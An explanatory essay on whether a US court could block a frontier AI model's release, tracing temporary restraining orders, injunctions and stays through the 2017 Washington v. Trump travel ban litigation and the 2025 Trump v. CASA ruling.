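# Could a court freeze the release of a frontier AI model? The 2017 travel ban order as a precedent

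## What kinds of court order can stop something before trial?

In the United States, a judge can order a person, a company or a government official to stop doing something before a trial has decided whether it is unlawful. Judges have this power because trials take months or years, and the harm may be irreversible by the time one ends. On February 3, 2017, for example, James Robart, a federal district judge in Seattle, suspended much of President Trump's first travel ban nationwide, four days after Washington State sued.

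A plaintiff could ask for the same kind of order against the release of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time). Whether a judge could grant it depends partly on which order the plaintiff seeks and whom it binds. Robart's order bound federal officials, but private companies build most frontier models, and some of the legal tools that work against a government agency cannot be used against a private company.

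### From the emergency order to the final injunction

An injunction is a court order that requires or forbids an action, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026). The fastest kind is the temporary restraining order (TRO), a short emergency order that keeps things as they are until the judge can hear both sides properly. In federal court, Rule 65 of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, in the United States Code (2010), governs both TROs and the slower injunctions that follow them.

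Under Rule 65, a judge may issue a TRO before the other side knows of the request. The plaintiff must first swear to specific facts showing that immediate and irreparable injury, meaning harm that money paid later could not repair, will occur before the opponent can respond. The plaintiff's lawyer must also certify in writing any efforts to give notice and why the court should not require it. The committee responsible for the rules disapproves of orders made after hearing only one side, and in its 1966 note it recommended at least telephoning the opposing lawyer. It accepts that notice can sometimes defeat the order's purpose, and in its 2001 note it gave the example of copyright infringers who might use advance notice to frustrate a seizure of their copies.

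A temporary restraining order (TRO) issued without notice expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for up to the same length of time for good cause, or the restrained party agrees to a longer extension. That party can ask the judge to dissolve the order on two days' notice. The hearing on a longer-lasting injunction takes priority over almost everything else on the judge's calendar.

A preliminary injunction lasts longer, normally until the court decides the case. A judge can issue one only after notice to the other side, and usually holds a hearing first. Under Rule 65, the judge can combine the trial with that hearing. Even if the judge keeps them separate, evidence from the hearing that would be admissible at trial becomes part of the trial record, so neither side has to present it again.

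A party can appeal a preliminary injunction immediately but ordinarily cannot appeal a TRO, which should expire before an appeals court could do much about it. An order's name alone does not determine whether it can be appealed, however. In *State of Washington v. Trump* (2017), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed to review Robart's TRO as though it were a preliminary injunction. It did so because both sides had argued the matter vigorously before Robart, the order had no expiry date, and it was clearly going to last longer than 14 days.

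A court can issue a final, or permanent, injunction only after the plaintiff has won the case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025), the plaintiff must also show, among other things, that no other remedy, such as money damages, could cure the harm and that the injunction is in the public interest. Even then, the judge has discretion to refuse.

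In a case against a federal agency, a court can order another final remedy, vacatur, which sets aside the agency's action so that it has no effect on anyone. The plaintiff only has to prove that the action was unlawful. According to the Congressional Research Service, the traditional view is that vacatur differs from an injunction because it nullifies a decision rather than binding people. Since 2018, the Justice Department has disputed that courts have the power to vacate agency actions.

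### Two things called a stay

A stay is a suspension. An appeals court can stay a lower court's order while considering an appeal, and a court can also stay a government agency's action while considering whether the action is lawful.

In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the Supreme Court explained that an injunction directs someone's conduct, while a stay temporarily suspends the source of authority to act. Jean Marc Nken, a citizen of Cameroon whom the government had ordered to leave, wanted to remain in the United States while a court reviewed his case. A statute sharply restricted injunctions against such removals, but the Court held that the restriction did not apply because Nken was asking for a stay, which would suspend the removal order. Justice Alito, dissenting, thought the distinction highly technical, since either order would keep officials from deporting Nken.

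The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the default rules for challenging federal agencies in court. Section 705 of the Act lets a court postpone the effective date of an agency action "to the extent necessary to prevent irreparable injury" (*Relief pending review*, United States Code, 2009). An agency may also postpone its own action. *The Administrative Procedure Act's Stay Provision*, an essay in the George Washington Law Review, recommends section 705 as a way around the difficulties of injunctions against the government. Judge Gorton's 2026 order in *Venezuelan Association of Massachusetts v. United States Citizenship and Immigration Services* dealt with a request to suspend new immigration policies under the section. When the Supreme Court limited universal injunctions in 2025, it did not decide the scope of section 705 stays.

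The 2017 order was a temporary restraining order against federal officials, not a stay in either sense. Its text, which the legal database vLex reproduces under *Washington v. Trump*, restrained "Federal Defendants" and their officers, agents, employees and attorneys from enforcing five provisions of the travel ban. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of *Washington & Minnesota v. Trump*, the Justice Department asked the Ninth Circuit late on February 4 for a stay, which would have suspended Robart's order. The appeals court denied an immediate stay, and on February 9 it refused again after hearing argument.

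The difference matters to someone who wants to stop a private company. If a developer needed a federal permit to release a model, a court could suspend the permit under section 705. The developer would then lose its legal authority to release the model, even though the court had not ordered the developer itself to do anything. If the developer needs no permit, the court has nothing to suspend. The plaintiff then has to ask for a TRO or an injunction against the company, and has to find a law that the company is breaking or about to break.

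### What the person asking has to prove

The standard test for a preliminary injunction comes from a case about the Navy's sonar training off southern California, in waters with at least 37 species of marine mammal. Environmental groups sued because the Navy had not prepared a full environmental impact statement. The trial court let the exercises continue under six restrictions. The Navy challenged two of them, which required it to shut down its sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards and to reduce sonar power in certain water conditions.

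The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), sided with the Navy. A plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction, it held, must establish four things:

- that the plaintiff is likely to succeed on the merits, meaning the legal claim itself;
- that the plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- that the balance of equities, roughly the hardship to each side, tips in the plaintiff's favor;
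- that an injunction is in the public interest.

The lower courts had said that a plaintiff with a strong legal claim need show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court called that too lenient, but it ruled for the Navy on a different ground. The Ninth Circuit had calculated from the Navy's own figures that the exercises would cause 564 physical injuries to marine mammals and 170,000 disturbances of their behavior. The Supreme Court was willing to assume that the plaintiffs had shown irreparable harm, but held that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed any such harm. It never decided whether they had a good legal claim. A plaintiff can therefore have a good claim, prove irreparable harm, and still lose on the public interest. The Court added that a similar permanent injunction would also be wrong, since the plaintiffs claimed that the Navy had to prepare an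 impact statement, not that it had to stop using sonar.

*Winter* left open how the four parts of the test fit together, including whether a very strong showing on one part can make up for a weaker showing on another. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, thought it could, and would have allowed an injunction on a lesser likelihood of harm where the plaintiff was very likely to win. Morath's *A Mild Winter*, a law review article on environmental injunctions, criticizes the Court for endorsing the test without explaining how to apply it.

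The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and Washington State, kept a sliding scale that relaxes only the showing on the merits. In *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011), it held that a plaintiff who raises "serious questions" about the merits, without proving likely success, can get an injunction if the balance of hardships tips sharply in the plaintiff's favor. The plaintiff must still show that the order serves the public interest and, as *Winter* requires, that irreparable harm is likely. The likelihood requirement matters a good deal when the feared harm is a catastrophe that may never happen.

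Other federal courts are stricter. In 2025 an individual plaintiff asked a court in Virginia for a TRO against nine defendants, including several AI companies, over alleged infringement of a system called ResonanceOS. In its brief opposing the order, OpenAI (2025) cited decisions from that court that require a judge to refuse a TRO if the plaintiff fails any one of the four parts of the test. It also argued that the court had no power over it because it was incorporated in Delaware, had its main place of business in California, and had done nothing relevant in Virginia. The brief is one side's argument, not a ruling, but defendants routinely raise this objection to jurisdiction, and a plaintiff in a hurry can lose days by suing in the wrong place.

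A plaintiff seeking a temporary restraining order (TRO) must show essentially the same things as one seeking a preliminary injunction, even though a TRO lasts only days. The Ninth Circuit has called the two standards "substantially identical". The plaintiff also has less time to gather evidence for a TRO.

*Nken* sets out a similar list for a stay pending appeal. The court asks whether the applicant has made a strong showing of likely success and will suffer irreparable injury without a stay, whether a stay will substantially injure the other parties, and where the public interest lies. The first two factors matter most, and the applicant must show more than a mere possibility of each. When the government is the opposing party, its interest and the public interest merge. The Court also held that removal from the country is not in itself an irreparable injury, because a person who wins the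 case from abroad can be brought back.

The party asking for a stay carries the burden, so in a case like Washington's the burden changes sides on appeal. To get the TRO from Judge Robart, the states had to show that they were likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm. The government then had to show the Ninth Circuit that its appeal was likely to succeed and that leaving the TRO in place would do irreparable harm, and it showed neither. Whoever wins the first order therefore has a real advantage, at least for the weeks an appeal takes.

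### What the order must contain, and what happens to those who disobey

Rule 65 also requires the plaintiff to provide security, usually a bond, to cover the costs and damages of a party later found to have been wrongly restrained. The judge sets the amount. The federal government and its agencies are exempt, but states, companies and private individuals are not. A developer could claim very large losses for each week that a major product is delayed, so an advocacy group might find it harder to post the bond than to meet the legal test for an order.

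Every TRO and injunction must state the judge's reasons and its specific terms, and must describe the forbidden or required acts in reasonable detail rather than simply refer to the complaint. An order not to release "anything dangerous" would hardly meet that standard.

An injunction or restraining order binds the parties, their officers, agents, employees and attorneys, and anyone else who acts in concert with them, if they have actual notice of it. Judge Robart's travel ban order followed this wording closely. Outsiders who act independently are not bound, so an injunction against one AI company would not stop its competitors, though it would bind a partner that knowingly helped the company get around it.

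Contempt is disobedience of a court order. Judges use civil contempt to force compliance, for example by imposing a fine that grows every day until the party obeys, or by jailing a person until they comply. Criminal contempt punishes disobedience that has already happened. A party that thinks an order is mistaken can appeal or ask for a stay, but must normally obey it in the meantime. Vague orders are hard to enforce through contempt. Under a traditional rule that the Supreme Court restated in *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), a judge should not hold someone in civil contempt if there is fair ground to doubt that the order forbade what they did.

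State courts have their own versions of all these orders. Minnesota's rule on TROs without notice (*Rule 65. Injunctions*, Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes) is close to the federal one. The tests for granting an order can differ from the federal tests more than the procedure does. California judges weigh both how likely the plaintiff is to win and how much each side would be harmed in the meantime. The California Supreme Court held in *Butt v. State of California* (1992) that a stronger showing on one makes up for a weaker showing on the other.

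### How a frontier model reaches its users

Companies rarely release a model all at once. The developer's own staff usually use it first. They test it and may use it to write code or help with research, sometimes for months, and outsiders may not know it exists.

In many cases, the developer next gives limited access to selected outsiders, such as safety testers, government evaluators or a few business customers, typically through accounts it can close.

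In a hosted release, the wider public gets access through a website, an app, or an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The model stays on servers the developer controls, whether owned or rented. The developer can cut off access, return users to an earlier version (a rollback), or change the model and release it again. It may also open access gradually, to paying subscribers before everyone else or in one country before another.

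In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can download the model, run it and alter it without the developer's help. Taking down the original files doesn't remove the copies other people have already made. A court could order a developer to switch off a hosted model weeks after its launch and still keep most people from using it, but it has to issue an order against an open-weight release before the developer publishes the files.

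## How did the 2017 order stop the travel ban, and how long did it last?

President Trump signed Executive Order 13769 on January 27, 2017, a week after he took office. It barred citizens of seven mostly Muslim countries (Iran, Iraq, Libya, Somalia, Sudan, Syria and Yemen) from entering the United States for 90 days. It also suspended refugee admissions for 120 days, and indefinitely for Syrians. Once admissions resumed, officials were to give priority to refugees persecuted as members of a religious minority.

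The ban was in force for seven days before Judge Robart's temporary restraining order (TRO) blocked it, and it stayed blocked until the president replaced it in March. Judges in Hawaii and Maryland then blocked the replacement. No version of the ban was in force again until June 29, three days after the Supreme Court let the government enforce part of the second version. The lawsuits delayed the policy for months and changed its contents, but the Court upheld a third version in June 2018.

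### Seven days from signature to restraining order

The ban took effect at once. Officials detained some travelers at airports and turned others away, and airlines refused to board people bound for the United States. By February 3 the government had revoked about 60,000 visas, and possibly as many as 100,000, according to The Texas Tribune's *Federal judge temporarily blocks Trump's entry order nationwide* (2017).

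Washington's attorney general, Bob Ferguson, sued on January 30 and asked for a TRO the same day. Josh Blackman (2017), a law professor who attacked the resulting decisions in *The 9th Circuit's Contrived Comedy of Errors in Washington v. Trump*, notes that the state's solicitor general planned the challenge well before Trump signed the order. Minnesota joined the suit on February 1. The Justice Department started late because the acting attorney general, Sally Yates, had refused to let it defend the ban. It filed its response on February 2, after Trump had fired her.

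In its emergency *Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, the attorney general's office said the administration had repeatedly changed its reading of the ban within 48 hours. Federal officials had used the ban to keep out lawful permanent residents (green card holders). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the state filed its complaint with sworn statements about the effects on students and employees from officials at Amazon, Expedia, the University of Washington and Washington State University.

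Robart heard the motion on the afternoon of February 3 and gave each side half an hour. Noah Purcell, the state's solicitor general, told him that six federal judges had already blocked parts of the ban for particular plaintiffs. But on the same day, a federal judge in Massachusetts denied other challengers a preliminary injunction.

The hearing transcript (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2017) shows that Robart pressed both sides. He asked Purcell whether refugees and visa holders who had never entered the country had a constitutional right to equal protection. Purcell answered that they probably did not, and that the case focused on people who were living in the United States or had lived there and left. Robart also said it was "a bit of a reach" to infer hostility to Islam from a remark Trump had made while campaigning.

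Michelle Bennett, arguing for the Justice Department, relied on section 212(f) of the Immigration and Nationality Act (8 U.S.C. § 1182(f)), which lets the president suspend the entry of "any class of aliens" if he finds that their entry would harm the country's interests. She pointed out that Congress and the Obama administration had already imposed extra visa requirements connected with the same seven countries because of terrorism. She also argued that the universities' losses were speculative and indirect. If a state could sue because a federal policy kept some of its students away, she said, states could challenge almost any federal law.

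Robart asked Bennett how many people from the seven countries had been arrested since the September 11 attacks, and she did not know. "The answer to that is none, as best I can tell," he said. He was mistaken. Blackman cites an Iraqi refugee in Houston who pleaded guilty in October 2016 to supporting the Islamic State group. A judge deciding an emergency motion after an hour of argument has little chance to check such a statement, and the lawyer who might have corrected it had been on the case for only a few days.

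At the end of the hearing, Robart granted the TRO. He found that the states had satisfied all four parts of the *Winter* test and would also have passed the Ninth Circuit's more flexible test. He required no bond. The government asked him to confine the order to Washington and Minnesota, but he made it nationwide because he thought the Constitution and Congress both called for uniform immigration rules. He also refused to suspend it while the government decided whether to appeal.

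He issued a seven-page written order that evening so that the Ninth Circuit could review his decision. He did not specify in it which part of the Constitution the ban probably violated.

### How officials restored the old rules

The Department of Homeland Security announced early the next afternoon that it had stopped enforcing the blocked sections. According to the *Department of Homeland Security Statement on Feb. 3 Court Ruling* (2017), the department was suspending the computer rules that flagged affected travelers, and its inspectors would return to standard procedure. In the same statement, it called the ban "lawful and appropriate" and promised that the Justice Department would defend it.

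The State Department let people travel on visas it had treated as cancelled, as MPR News reported in *US suspends enforcement of travel ban, DOJ moves to appeal* (2017). It also began booking refugees' journeys again and hoped arrivals would resume within two days. Qatar Airways and Etihad Airways said they would carry passengers from the seven countries. Trump's officials carried out the ruling even as he attacked Robart on Twitter as a "so-called judge" and said higher courts would overturn it.

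The government could stop enforcing the ban quickly because everyone who enforced it answered to the defendants. The states had sued the president and the officials in charge of immigration and visas, whose instructions could reach airport inspectors and consulates within hours. The airlines were not parties to the case, but they had turned passengers away because the government told them to, so they stopped when the government changed its instructions.

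The ban was also easier to stop because it was a written policy with numbered sections. Robart could list the sections officials must not enforce, so nobody needed to argue about what he had forbidden. An order against an unwritten practice or a risk that nobody has yet defined would be much harder to draft and obey.

Within days of the ban, the states could describe particular students and scholars who were stuck abroad, so they did not have to predict how it might harm their universities. On February 4, officials could also go back to the settled rules they had used to issue visas and inspect travelers until January 27.

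### Why the Ninth Circuit left the order in place

The government appealed on February 4 and asked the Ninth Circuit to suspend the TRO immediately. The court refused to act before hearing from the states and allowed two days for written arguments. The states' papers included a declaration by ten former national security officials, among them former secretaries of state Madeleine Albright and John Kerry. The officials said that no particular threat justified the ban and that it damaged national security.

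Three judges, William Canby, Richard Clifton and Michelle Friedland, heard argument by telephone on February 7. Two days later they unanimously declined to suspend the TRO. Their opinion was far more detailed than Robart's order, and it became the main precedent in the early travel ban cases.

The states argued that the government couldn't appeal yet because Robart had issued only a TRO. But the Ninth Circuit allowed the appeal, treating his order as a preliminary injunction partly because the government claimed it needed emergency relief to help prevent terrorism.

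**Whether the states could sue.** A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. The states relied on injuries to their public universities, which are part of the state government under state law. The ban had kept two visiting scholars from reaching Washington State University. The University of Washington had been sponsoring visas for three prospective employees who could no longer come, and it had already paid for two interns' visa applications. The court needed only two steps to connect these losses to the ban. The ban kept people out of the country, and some of them would otherwise have studied or worked at the universities.

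That gave the states standing to sue in their own right. The court also let them assert the constitutional rights of their students and staff, as earlier courts had let schools do for pupils and doctors do for patients. It did not decide whether a state could sue on behalf of all its residents.

The government argued that courts could not review the president's decision at all, even if it violated constitutional rights. The judges agreed that they owed the president considerable deference on immigration and national security, but found no precedent for giving up review altogether.

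The government relied on *Kleindienst v. Mandel*, a 1972 Supreme Court case about a Marxist journalist whom the government had refused to admit. The Court held that if the executive gives a "facially legitimate and bona fide reason" for keeping someone out, courts will not examine the decision further. The Ninth Circuit said this rule applied only to decisions about individual visas and did not cover a sweeping policy that the president himself had announced.

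The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking away a person's liberty without due process of law, which normally means notice and a chance to object. The travel ban provided neither. The government argued that most of the people affected had no due process rights, but it could not show this for permanent residents returning from abroad.

The government then argued that the ban no longer covered permanent residents, because Donald McGahn, the White House counsel, had issued guidance exempting them. The judges doubted that a White House lawyer could amend an order signed by the president or bind the departments that enforced it. They also doubted that this interpretation would last, because the government had already changed its interpretation several times.

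The court only had to find that the government had not made the strong showing on due process that a stay requires, not that the ban was unconstitutional. The states also claimed that the ban discriminated against Muslims. The judges called those allegations serious but left them for later.

The government proposed limiting the temporary restraining order to permanent residents and other foreigners who had been admitted before and were abroad or wanted to travel. The court refused because this would leave out other people who might have claims, such as American citizens seeking visas for foreign spouses.

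The appeals court also declined to limit the TRO to Washington and Minnesota. Another federal appeals court had held that immigration policy must be uniform, and the government had not shown that courts were likely to reject this view. Nor had the government proposed a workable order that allowed for the country's many ports of entry and connecting routes. Travelers bound for Seattle, for example, may land in another state first. Four days later, a federal judge in Virginia limited an injunction against the same ban to that state, so a narrower order was at least possible.

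The court weighed the harm to the government of leaving the ban blocked against the harm to the states of reinstating it. The government offered no evidence that anyone from the seven countries had carried out a terrorist attack in the United States, and did not explain why the ban had to return immediately. The court noted that the TRO had only returned the country to the position it had been in for many years. When the government objected that judges cannot see classified information about threats, the court answered that the government could file such material under seal. The states had described separated families and residents stranded abroad. The judges recognized a public interest in national security as well as in travel and freedom from discrimination, and concluded that these interests did not justify a stay.

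### What the critics said, and the replies

On February 10 a Ninth Circuit judge asked colleagues to vote on whether to reconsider the decision en banc, which in that court means before a panel of eleven judges. Neither side had requested this. The proposal needed votes from 13 of the court's 25 active judges, as Just Security noted in *…and the Ninth Circuit Weighs Back in on the Original Travel Ban…*, and it failed. By the time the court announced the result in March, the government had dropped its appeal, and the remaining question was whether to vacate the opinion. Five judges thought the court should have done so and published their reasons with the order denying reconsideration.

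Blackman found both the travel ban and the decision against it "deeply regrettable". He objected first to the court's willingness to hear the appeal, because Robart's order contained almost no reasoning and a hearing on a preliminary injunction would have produced evidence from both sides. He also thought the court contradicted itself by treating the terrorist threat as serious enough to justify an early appeal but not a stay. At the oral argument, Judge Clifton had said he was reluctant to wait because he found it hard to imagine that such a sweeping order should escape appellate review. If the court had refused to hear the appeal, the TRO would have stayed in force anyway, so Blackman's objection bears more on whether the court should have set a precedent than on whether the government should have won.

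Blackman's criticism that the court never mentioned section 1182(f), the president's main source of authority, is harder to answer. Under Justice Robert Jackson's framework from a 1952 case about the seizure of steel mills, presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action. Blackman argued that the judges should therefore have begun with a strong presumption in the government's favor. Purcell had pointed to a later statute that forbids discrimination by nationality in issuing immigrant visas. Blackman replied that it does not cover temporary visas, or refugees, who have no visas.

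Judge Jay Bybee's dissent, which the other four dissenters joined, focused on *Mandel*. He thought a president's decision about national security deserved at least as much deference as a consular officer's decision about one visa. He also cited *Fiallo v. Bell*, a 1977 case the three judges had not discussed, in which the Supreme Court applied the *Mandel* test to a broad immigration policy that Congress had set by statute. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, called Bybee's dissent the most articulate case for the ban that any sitting federal judge had yet made.

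Judge Marsha Berzon, who had voted against reconsideration, replied that none of the cases Bybee cited involved the government revoking permission to enter that it had already given to whole groups of people. *Fiallo* is hard to reconcile with the court's statement that *Mandel* never applies to high-level policy, but Berzon's distinction supports a narrower version of the ruling, which would protect people who already held green cards or visas.

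Judge Alex Kozinski objected to the breadth of the TRO. The ban covered hundreds of millions of people, he pointed out, and only a tiny proportion of them had any legal status in the United States, yet the court had relied on the rights of this small group to keep the whole ban suspended. "This St. Bernard is being wagged by a flea on its tail," he wrote. He would have kept the TRO for people with lawful status and let the government enforce the ban against everyone else. Berzon answered that the small group included tens of thousands of people whose approved visas the government had revoked. Kozinski was counting everyone the ban might exclude, while Berzon was counting people who had been about to travel or might need to return. Neither figure rules out a narrower order, but the government waited until its last written argument to propose exempting anyone besides permanent residents.

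Judge Carlos Bea accepted that the universities' wasted spending gave the states standing, but he objected that the states had then won on rights they did not have. A state is not a "person" under the Fifth Amendment, and the Supreme Court had held in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966) that a state cannot invoke its citizens' constitutional rights against the federal government. The three judges had tried to avoid this obstacle by treating the states as universities asserting the rights of their own students and staff. Bea thought the precedents did not extend that far.

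Kozinski also warned against using campaign speeches as evidence of a president's motives. He feared that lawyers would search a politician's whole past for damaging remarks, and that an official could never escape an unwise promise. Robart had expressed similar doubts at the hearing. The three appeals judges had held that courts may consider such evidence, but did not decide how much it proved.

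Judges Berzon and Stephen Reinhardt mostly declined to debate these points because there was no longer an appeal to decide. But Berzon added that the government's conduct weakened its claim of urgency, since it had taken weeks to write a new ban and then delayed the start by another ten days.

### How the president replaced the ban

After the Ninth Circuit's decision, Robart ordered the parties to begin discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence. On February 13 the government told him that it would seek further review in the Ninth Circuit, but within days it told the appeals court that the president would replace the ban instead of continuing the litigation. Two further versions of the ban followed.

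| Version | Whom it kept out | When the entry ban was in force |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13769, January 27, 2017 | Citizens of seven countries for 90 days; refugees for 120 days; Syrian refugees indefinitely | January 27 to February 3, 2017 |
| Executive Order 13780, March 6, 2017 | Citizens of six countries for 90 days; refugees for 120 days | June 29 to September 24, 2017, only for people without close ties to the United States |
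| Proclamation 9645, September 24, 2017 | Various groups of citizens of eight countries, indefinitely | In part, with interruptions, from September 2017; in full from December 2017 |

The second version removed Iraq from the list and exempted permanent residents and people who already had valid visas, the groups with the strongest due process claims. It also dropped the preference for religious minorities and the special ban on Syrian refugees, and was not to take effect until March 16. The government dismissed its appeal two days after the president signed the new order.

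Washington argued that Robart's injunction still applied because the new order repeated the 90-day ban on entry and the 120-day suspension of refugee admissions, both of which he had already blocked. In its *Response to Defendants' Notice of Filing of Executive Order* (2017), the attorney general's office accepted that a defendant may ask for a change to an injunction, but argued that the court must decide whether to allow it, because otherwise the government could escape any order by withdrawing a policy and reissuing it under another number.

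Robart would not rule on whether the old injunction covered the second ban until somebody filed a motion. The states filed one on March 13, along with a proposed new complaint that added California, Maryland, Massachusetts, New York and Oregon. On March 16 he refused to extend the injunction. An order issued that day by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington (2017) recounts the history of the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, he saw "substantial distinctions" between the two bans, including the second ban's delayed start, its removal of Iraq and its lack of a preference for religious minorities.

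The states therefore had to win again on the new text, even though its main purpose had not changed. They had asked for a second TRO on March 15 in case Robart ruled against them. A plaintiff could face the same problem if a developer withdraws an AI model, alters it and releases it under a new name.

The states did not need a second order from Robart. On March 15, hours before the new ban was due to start, Judge Derrick Watson in Hawaii blocked its travel and refugee provisions nationwide. Watson's *Order Granting TRO* (2017) noted that Robart's injunction against the first version was still in force that day. On March 16 Judge Theodore Chuang in Maryland also blocked the six-country ban nationwide. Both judges relied on Trump's statements about Muslims to find a likely violation of the First Amendment's Establishment Clause, which forbids the government to favor or disfavor a religion.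 Watson treated the Ninth Circuit's February decision as binding on the use of such evidence. Robart put the states' new motion on hold for as long as Watson's order or an equally broad injunction lasted.

### How the Supreme Court let the ban return

Two appeals courts largely upheld the Hawaii and Maryland injunctions in the spring of 2017. On June 26 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeals and suspended part of both injunctions in the meantime. The government could enforce the second ban, except against people with "a credible claim of a bona fide relationship" with a person or organization in the United States. Close relatives of American residents qualified for the exception, as did students admitted to American universities and workers with American job offers.

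This compromise resembled the narrower order Kozinski had wanted in March, but it exempted people based on their ties to the United States rather than their lawful status. Justices Thomas, Alito and Gorsuch would have let the government enforce the whole ban. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOS implements Travel Ban after preliminary injunctions lifted*, the State Department instructed its posts to apply the ban from the evening of June 29, without revoking any visas. This avoided much of the confusion of January, when officials had cancelled visas and turned back people already on their way.

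The second version's entry ban expired on September 24, before the Supreme Court could hear the case. Trump signed the third version the same day. It indefinitely restricted entry by various groups of citizens of Chad, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Somalia, Syria, Venezuela and Yemen. Officials had prepared it after a worldwide review of how well foreign governments shared information about travelers. The Court dismissed the appeals over the earlier versions without deciding whether either was lawful.

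Washington and five other states filed a new *Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* before Robart in October, and he scheduled a hearing for October 30. On October 17, before that hearing, Watson blocked most of the third version of the ban nationwide. Chuang followed with a narrower injunction that protected people with close ties to the United States. Robart again put the states' motion on hold because the Hawaii injunction already gave them what they wanted.

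On December 4 the Supreme Court stayed both injunctions in full. Only Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor noted that they would have refused. The stay let the government enforce all of the third ban until the Court ruled more than six months later, but it did not settle whether the ban was lawful.

On June 26, 2018, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Trump v. Hawaii* that the challengers were unlikely to succeed, and reversed the Hawaii injunction. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, held that section 1182(f) gives the president broad discretion to decide whose entry to suspend, and for how long. He reasoned that the law against nationality discrimination did not limit this power because it deals with issuing immigrant visas, not with who may enter. Blackman had criticized the Ninth Circuit for neglecting section 1182(f), and had read the discrimination law much as Roberts did.

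On religious discrimination, the majority considered Trump's statements but gave them little weight. It asked only whether the policy was plausibly related to a legitimate purpose, and concluded that it was related to national security. It relied on the worldwide review, the removal of countries from the list, and the exceptions and waivers in the third version. The January ban lacked most of these features. Justice Sotomayor, in a dissent joined by Justice Ginsburg, argued that a reasonable observer would still see hostility to Muslims behind the policy, however often the government repackaged it. Justice Breyer, in a dissent joined by Justice Kagan, doubted that officials were granting the promised waivers.

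*Trump v. Hawaii* weakens the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, but it does not show that Robart was wrong to block the first ban. The third version of the ban exempted permanent residents and did not revoke existing visas, so the Supreme Court did not have to decide whether the president could, without a hearing, shut out people who already had permission to live in or visit the country. The majority also declined to say whether a judge may block a policy nationwide.

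Washington dropped its lawsuit on November 5, 2018, and the other states followed four days later. The third ban stayed in force, with changes to the list of countries, until President Biden revoked it on January 20, 2021.

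## Could a judge issue such a nationwide order today?

A federal judge could still block a policy like the travel ban nationwide, but would need a different reason from Judge Robart's. He made his order nationwide because he thought immigration rules should be uniform. On June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* that federal courts probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions, which bar the government from applying a policy to anyone, including people who did not sue. A judge must now find that no narrower order would protect the plaintiffs, or use another legal tool.

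The ruling is a smaller obstacle to a suit against an AI developer. It limits whom an order may protect, but protecting even one plaintiff may require the developer to switch a model off for everyone.

### The birthright citizenship cases

On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14160. It directed federal agencies to stop recognizing the citizenship of children born in the United States if their mothers were in the country unlawfully or temporarily and their fathers were neither citizens nor permanent residents. Judges in Maryland, Massachusetts and Washington State each found the order probably unlawful and barred officials from applying it to anyone.

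The Washington State case has the same name as the 2017 case, *Washington v. Trump*, and came before the same federal district court. Washington, Arizona, Illinois and Oregon sued the day after Trump signed the order. Judge John Coughenour granted a temporary restraining order two days later and a preliminary injunction on February 6.

The government asked the Supreme Court to decide only whether judges could protect people who had not sued, not whether the citizenship order was lawful. Morrison (2025) notes in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.*, a response in the George Washington Law Review, that no judge had yet found the order valid and that the government had identified no specific harm from the three injunctions.

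The Court ruled 6–3 for the government. Justice Barrett's majority opinion suspended each injunction only to the extent that it went further than the plaintiffs needed. The Court told the lower courts to reconsider the injunctions rather than rewriting them itself, and it kept the citizenship order from taking effect for another 30 days.

### Why the majority looked to 1789

Barrett's argument was historical. The Judiciary Act of 1789 lets federal courts hear suits "in equity", the branch of English law that injunctions come from. Under a 1999 precedent, *Grupo Mexicano*, the Act allows only remedies that resemble those of England's Court of Chancery in 1789. Chancery's orders generally covered only the parties to a case, and Barrett found nothing like a universal injunction among them.

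American courts were slow to begin issuing nationwide orders. Some scholars date the first to 1963, when a federal appeals court barred the Labor Department from enforcing a wage ruling against the entire electric motor and generator industry. Mila Sohoni, a Stanford law professor who filed a brief in *CASA*, has pointed to possible examples from 1913, 1925 and 1943. Justice Barrett replied that even these came too late, more than a century after the country's founding.

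The plaintiffs' best historical comparison was the bill of peace, which let Chancery settle a dispute for a whole group, such as a lord's tenants, without making each member a party. Barrett answered that those groups were small and close-knit, and that every member was bound by the result, win or lose. She considered the class action the modern equivalent of the bill of peace.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, accused the majority of limiting courts' equitable powers to those that existed in 1789. She argued that the government suffers no irreparable harm when it cannot enforce a plainly unconstitutional order. In a passage quoted by Good Morning America, she wrote that the ruling makes constitutional guarantees "meaningful in name only" for people who have not sued. Jackson, in a separate dissent, called the ruling "an existential threat to the rule of law". Barrett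 accused Jackson of "embracing an imperial Judiciary".

Sotomayor's best evidence was *Ex parte Young*, a 1908 case in which the Supreme Court let a federal court stop a state official from enforcing an unconstitutional law. English Chancery judges could not have issued such an order against the Crown's officers. Barrett replied that *Young* grew out of older suits against officials. But Sohoni (2026) points out in *In CASA You Missed It* that the American cases Barrett cited date from the 1820s and 1873. If equity could develop for 84 years after the Judiciary Act of 1789, it is hard to see why it had to stop before the twentieth century.

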